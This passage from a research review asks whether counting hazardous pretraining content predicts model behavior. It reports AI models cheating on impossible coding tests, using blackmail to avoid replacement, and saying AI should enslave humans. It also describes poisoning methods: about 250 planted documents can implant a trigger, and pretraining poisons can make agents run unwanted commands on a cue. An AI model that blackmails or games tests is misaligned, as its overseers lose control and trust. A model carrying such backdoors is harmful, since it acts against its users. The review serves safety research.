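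Tice and colleagues trained each model once, and they describe their two-answer questions as simplistic. The post-training safety data mostly covered misuse and toxicity rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test. More relevant post-training might have closed the gap.

A small experiment with artificial data suggests that pretraining text may also change the effects of later training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 percent, then fine-tuned each model to misbehave in one narrow area. On the hardest task, misbehavior in other areas rose from about 7 to 15 percent as the share grew. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15 and 18 percent.

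### Attempts at larger scale

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model from 2025. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model: one trained on 340 million tokens of good-conduct documents, one on the same amount of misconduct documents, and one on neither. They then trained all three to reason about math and code through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. They left out safety training because it could have obscured the documents' effect.

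On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and all three usually chose the good answer. The order mostly disappeared on tests less like the documents, such as conversations that had led earlier models to deceive users and a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to avoid replacement. The good-conduct version did better in the blackmail scenario, but the misconduct version did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Average scores did not differ significantly when the models worked as agents on tasks that gave them chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems.

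Models trained on either set of documents also scored at least as well on every conversational test as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that reading either kind of document about alignment may make the subject more salient to the model. If so, the effect comes from the documents' subject, which researchers would miss by counting only misconduct stories. However, the experiment did not test filtering, and 340 million tokens may have been too few.

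In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models of up to 110 billion parameters an invented job, choosing which of five ships to send on a trading run. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Each model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same ship. They then tested the models on cases where the two conflicted.

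After training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) with ones that favored profit over the charter, totaling fewer than 100,000 tokens, the rate fell to 13 percent. The reverse had a smaller effect, with a model trained on profit documents going from choosing profit 92 percent of the time to 46 percent.

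Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned the task by imitation, but by only 8 points when it learned through reinforcement learning without reasoning first.

The task is fictional, and a model has no earlier habits in choosing ships, so real misconduct might be harder to induce or suppress. But the result shows why a count of pretraining documents may fail to predict behavior. The documents determined what the model did when later training didn't cover the choice of ship, but a small amount of later training on that choice outweighed them.

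### Does filtering work for knowledge but not for propensities?

Li et al. and Maini et al. both suggested that a model has to know about harmful behavior to avoid it. O'Brien et al. noted that this doesn't fit their own results, in which filtering made models durably ignorant of hazardous biology. They proposed that the idea holds only for propensities, such as toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests, and that filtering can still keep models from learning precise knowledge.

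The biology experiments and the retest of the 1.7-billion-parameter models fit this hypothesis. So does Baines and colleagues' finding that the model that switched to profit still knew the documents after its behavior changed. It could recite the charter's rules, and in conversation it endorsed them about as often as before.

Other results fit less well. Filtering clearly reduces the propensity of base models to write abuse, as the early experiments found. It also reduced a propensity in Tice and colleagues' experiment, where the filtered model chose misaligned answers less often than the ordinary one. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators, which produced more unsafe images as the unsafe share of their training data rose. Fine-tuning on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe output in every model, including those pretrained on filtered data.

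Some evidence also suggests that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it didn't see in pretraining. When Rathi and Radford hid medical tokens from a model during pretraining, it was better than the unfiltered model at learning to refuse medical questions while still answering others, whether it refused in prose or with a single special token. Medical questions are easy to recognize by subject, though. A harmful request may share its subject and most of its words with a harmless one, so telling them apart could take more experience with harmful text.

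The difference between knowledge and propensities may have more to do with post-training than with filtering. Ordinary post-training contains many examples of how to behave and very little virology, so it can overwrite a good or bad habit from pretraining but rarely supplies a missing fact. If this explanation is right, filtering changes both knowledge and propensities in the base model, but only the change in knowledge tends to last. Missing knowledge should also return if later training supplies it. It did so after little additional training in the protein models, and much more slowly in O'Brien and colleagues' language models.

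Nobody has tested the hypothesis within a single set of models. The models filtered for biology had no instruction training, so they couldn't show how filtering affects refusal, and the retest of the models filtered for toxicity did not measure specialized knowledge separately. The two sets of models also differed in filters, corpora and model sizes. A fair test would remove abusive text and hazardous biology from the same corpus with equal recall, give every model the same post-training, and measure both outcomes before and after that training.

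### Direct evidence on refusal

Few of these experiments measured whether models comply with requests they should refuse. The table lists those that changed the amount of toxic or harmful text in pretraining.

| Study | Parameters | Comparison | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion | 10% 4chan data against none | 82% against 80% without steering, 38.5% against 46% with strong steering |
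| *Safety Pretraining* | 1.7 billion | Safest text only against all text | 43.8% against 38.8% after math fine-tuning |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Safe text only against safe text followed by rewritten text and refusals | Highest with safe text only, in base models |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Filtered against unfiltered | Slightly lower after harmful fine-tuning, much higher with harmful examples in the prompt |

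Most of the results suggest that filtering makes refusal slightly worse or leaves it about the same. Three of the four studies use the same family of models and the same filtered data, so their results are not fully independent. Li and colleagues tested 200 requests that were automatically optimized to get past the model's defenses. With a sample that size, the 7.5-point gap with steering has a standard error of about 5 points and could be due to chance. Their models had also never learned to refuse, and steering reduced compliance as a side effect of making them less toxic.

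A model can also score well on a refusal test because it saw the test's prompts in training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), which examined how safety text at the end of pretraining affects refusal after DPO, found that 196 of 1,000 prompts in one widely used test overlapped with the safety text, 185 of them exactly. The researchers removed the overlapping prompts. This precaution is especially important when the added pretraining text consists of requests and refusals, as some of Maini and colleagues' did.

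No published experiment from 2026 appears to have varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining and then measured refusal in a model much larger than these. OpenAI deliberately left out refusal training, and Baines and colleagues tested a trading task. Developers of commercial models usually combine filtering with safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus and training a separate safety model, whose behavior the developers transferred to the final model. Such a model's refusals of harmful requests can't alone show whether the filtering helped.

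## When very little content, or none, changes behavior

Most of the experiments described so far added or removed at least a tenth of a percent of a model's training data. Some researchers have changed a model's behavior with several hundred times less data, and others with data that showed no sign of the behavior. An auditor could measure the hazardous share of a corpus perfectly and still get no warning of these effects.

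### A fixed number of documents

Data poisoning means planting text in a corpus to change how models trained on it behave. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus to teach one narrow behavior, writing gibberish after a particular phrase. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text, and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

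Models of every size learned the behavior from 250 documents, but not from 100. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is a smaller share of the training data for larger models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share planted with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

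If success had depended on the documents' share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 of them to match the smallest. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, 250 such documents would make up 1 token in 36 million, but the experiments used far smaller corpora.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many planted examples this took.

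A random sample would almost certainly miss so few documents. If documents are as long on average as those in C4, the 260-billion-token corpus holds about 600 million of them, so 250 documents are 1 in 2.4 million. An auditor would need to read about 7 million random documents for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A classifier's false positives would far outnumber the 250 documents, as with any content this rare.

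Filtering also becomes harder to judge, because the recall a filter needs depends on how many documents someone planted. A filter must find 60 percent of 250 planted documents to leave only 100, the number that had no effect, and 96 percent if someone planted 2,500.

### The same count at different shares

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a less unusual behavior. They planted text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then measured how often a model gave the favored company the higher probability in otherwise identical statements. Models trained without the planted text did so slightly more than half the time.

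The dose is a share of tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a share can be converted to an approximate token count using the model's parameter count. The last two columns show how far the planted text shifted the preference, in percentage points.

| Planted tokens (approx.) | Parameters | Share | Shift in base model | Shift after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
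| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |

In the base models, similar numbers of examples had similar effects even when their shares of the training data differed tenfold. The same 0.01 percent share shifted the smaller model by 9.5 points and the larger one by 17.6. The amount of ordinary text may still matter, because larger models may learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution.

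Instruction training removed most of the shift, especially in the larger model. But a planted behavior can survive post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then trained them as agents that run commands on a computer. The models learned from planted text, which made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, to run an unwanted command when a particular cue appeared. After all the post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts with one kind of cue, and on 10.5 percent with another. A 600-million-parameter model did so on only 13.1 percent of prompts with the first cue.

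The behavior may have persisted because the post-training data never included the cue, and so never contradicted what the model had learned about it. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The amount of planted text mattered. In single runs with the second cue, the success rate was 20 percent when planted text made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, and 1.4 percent when it made up 0.0005 percent (2,500 documents). Because Hu and colleagues kept the corpus size fixed, these runs can't show whether the number of planted documents or their share of the corpus was responsible. Without the cue, the models almost never ran the command, and their scores on general tests were within a point of a clean model's. Ordinary behavioral tests would therefore have missed the problem, as would the corpus audit.

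### How much outside text could reach a corpus

Graf and colleagues also ran a simulation on Common Crawl pages to estimate how often text that someone adds to another person's web page would end up in a finished corpus. About 3.4 percent of pages carry such third-party text, 71.9 percent of it survives when software extracts the running text, and 5.5 percent of the resulting pages pass the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 0.13 percent of crawled pages would bring third-party text into the corpus.

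This figure estimates what would happen if somebody tried to add text to every page in the crawl, not how much such text is already there. The denominator also matters, because filtering removes most of a crawl. If pages with third-party text pass the filters about as often as other pages, up to 2.4 percent of pages in the finished corpus could carry it. Both numbers depend on a single filtering pipeline, and the simulation did not include defenses that websites might use against unwanted text.

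There is little evidence about how much machine-made junk is already in real corpora. Some website owners use tools that generate endless meaningless pages to tie up AI companies' crawlers. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for pages from one such tool in two of the crawls behind FineWeb, which together contain more than 443 million documents, and found a single page.

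One would expect this result, since Common Crawl had captured 36 of the tool's pages in those two crawls, and Zhang and colleagues found that FineWeb's filters keep about 3 percent of them. But the search covered only known pages from one tool, so 1 in 443 million is not an estimate of how common generated or planted text is.

A general audit would also reveal little about this page. FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985, although the text made no sense. Zhang and colleagues found the page because they knew which website to look for. For planted text, records of where documents came from may be more useful than another estimate of how much of the corpus is toxic.

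### Why planted text is a special case

The share of C4 that Mendu and colleagues flagged as toxic would amount to about 7.7 million documents. Another 250 would raise that number by 0.003 percent, so we should not conclude that 250 abusive pages can make a model abusive.

A planted cue is rare by design, so almost nothing else in the corpus affects what the model learns to write after it. Abusive replies are different because the corpus also contains millions of polite replies to similar remarks. Models recall facts more reliably as the number of relevant documents grows, with no sign of a fixed threshold. Souly and colleagues caution that they tested a narrow set of behaviors and that more complex ones may need more data.

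The poisoning results show that a low prevalence can't rule out behavior that a model learns from a small, consistent set of documents. If 0.01 percent of a 260-billion-token corpus is hazardous, that is still 26 million tokens, about 60 times as many as Souly and colleagues planted. The results don't refute the use of prevalence for common kinds of text.

### Facts that no document states

A model may also learn a fact that appears in no training document. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) begin *Connecting the Dots* with the problem that a developer could remove every statement of a dangerous fact but leave hints about it scattered across harmless documents.

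In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements about five cities referred to by meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. Each statement gave the distance or direction from one of these cities to a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. No single statement identified a city, so the models had to combine several to locate one. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also often pick out a typical food of the city's country.

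Another task required much more evidence. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on individual flips of coins that landed heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time. Telling the two apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers about the bias were rarely accurate, but the probabilities they assigned to each possible answer identified the coin used in training in 22 of 24 cases.

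A document-by-document audit of this training data would find nothing, because the information exists only in the combination of documents. Changing the threshold or improving the classifier wouldn't help.

These results come from fine-tuning, however, on datasets the researchers built around the hidden facts. In a web corpus, the same hints would be scattered among billions of irrelevant pages. The city task was also easier than inferring a removed fact, because the model had already learned from pretraining where Paris is and only had to link a new name to it. A model whose corpus lacked a step in making a toxin would have to work out the step itself.

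Treutlein and colleagues considered the ability too unreliable to matter for safety yet. But GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models, and today's models are far more capable than either. In a related test in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), after fine-tuning on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, GPT-4o could infer a chatbot's name from examples of its replies.

### Removing a fact and the clues to it

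Experiments that delete facts before training more closely resemble what a developer does when filtering a corpus. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, pretrained small models on about 5 billion tokens and identified facts the models had learned, such as a country's capital. They then removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of one of these facts, and sentences that mentioned only one half if that half was fairly rare, and trained again.

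Accuracy fell from 18.8 to 15.1 percent on one corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on another. These net drops combine larger losses with some gains. On the first corpus, the original model got about 113 facts right. The retrained model missed 52 of those but got about 30 others right. On the second corpus, it missed 261 of about 660 and gained about 160. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, made the model less likely to give Warsaw as a wrong answer to questions about other capitals, so it might now choose Prague for the Czech Republic. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model once.

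More than half of the learned facts survived filtering. The filter may have missed sentences that used other names for the same thing, and a model can sometimes guess an answer, such as a person's birthplace from their surname.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, retrained models on edited portions of their original data. The models partly retained a fact when the researchers broke up the places where both halves of it appeared together, but not when they removed every mention of the things the fact was about.

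Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, continued training an English-pretrained model on Persian text with selected facts removed. Deleting sentences that contained both a subject and the answer removed only 0.61 percent of the Persian text and left clues the model could use. When they deleted every sentence about the subject, most facts the model knew in English did not carry over into Persian.

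These studies suggest that the text around a fact helps a model learn it, even when no single sentence states it. An auditor who counts only explicit statements of a dangerous procedure will probably underestimate what a model can learn from a corpus. The results are also somewhat reassuring about broad filters, because models seldom reconstructed a fact once the surrounding clues were gone.

### Combining facts with and without written reasoning

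If models were good at combining facts they had learned separately, removing the most dangerous documents would achieve little. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this ability in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by fine-tuning four models on invented facts. A model might learn from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. It then had to say where Russ's spouse was born.

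The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. But when they had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, they did no better than chance on combinations they hadn't seen in training. They succeeded this way only if both facts had appeared in the same document or prompt, or if one was a real fact from pretraining.

Larger pretraining experiments also found that models are weak at combining facts silently. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models for a birth year that they could find only by first identifying another person. Models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 1 trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent accuracy without written reasoning, and smaller ones did worse. The large models lost most of their advantage over guessing when the test included 500 tokens of background text. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) concludes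 that models can learn this skill, but only with a great deal of training data.

This is a serious objection to the idea that pretraining alone will assemble dangerous knowledge from fragments. It is much less reassuring about finished models, because Balesni and colleagues' models answered well when they could write out the intermediate step, and current models routinely reason in writing before they answer.

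A model could therefore combine two harmless facts on request even if it never connected them in training, and a count of hazardous documents would not predict this.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

The most extreme results come from fine-tuning on data with no visible connection to the behavior. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain sequence, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

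Cloud and colleagues repeated the test with a teacher model that was broadly misaligned, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10 percent of open-ended questions, whereas the original model gave almost none. Language models prompted to look for the hidden traits couldn't reliably detect them in the data.

Transmission generally failed when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A simplified version of the mathematical argument explains why a shared base matters:

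1. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and those of the shared base model.
2. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about Jδ, where J is a matrix of how much each output changes with each parameter.
3. Training the student to imitate those outputs moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJδ.
4. The overlap between that step and δ is δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|², which is never negative.

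A small training step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it equally far away, whatever the prompts are about. The argument doesn't apply if the student starts from unrelated parameters.

This condition limits what the result implies for pretraining. A new model normally starts from fresh random parameters, so chatbot text on the web shouldn't transmit traits to it in this way. The condition can more easily hold after pretraining, when developers train a base model on text generated by a fine-tuned version of itself. They couldn't detect the risk by measuring hazardous content, because the same data is harmless to every other model. They would need a record of which model produced the data.

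### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none.

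Training on 500 distinct examples instead of 6,000, for the same number of steps, had a weaker effect. But an auditor searching either dataset for hostile statements about humans would have found none.

This result also comes from fine-tuning, and the 6,000 flawed programs made up the entire fine-tuning dataset. It doesn't mean that the same number would corrupt a model during pretraining. Web corpora already contain a lot of insecure code, mixed with far more text of other kinds. Later training can also have a disproportionately large effect, as in Baines and colleagues' trading task. The result is therefore a better reason to audit post-training data closely than to search a pretraining corpus for bad code.

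Such an audit would also have to account for context. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. The model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. A classifier applied only to the code would have given both datasets the same score.
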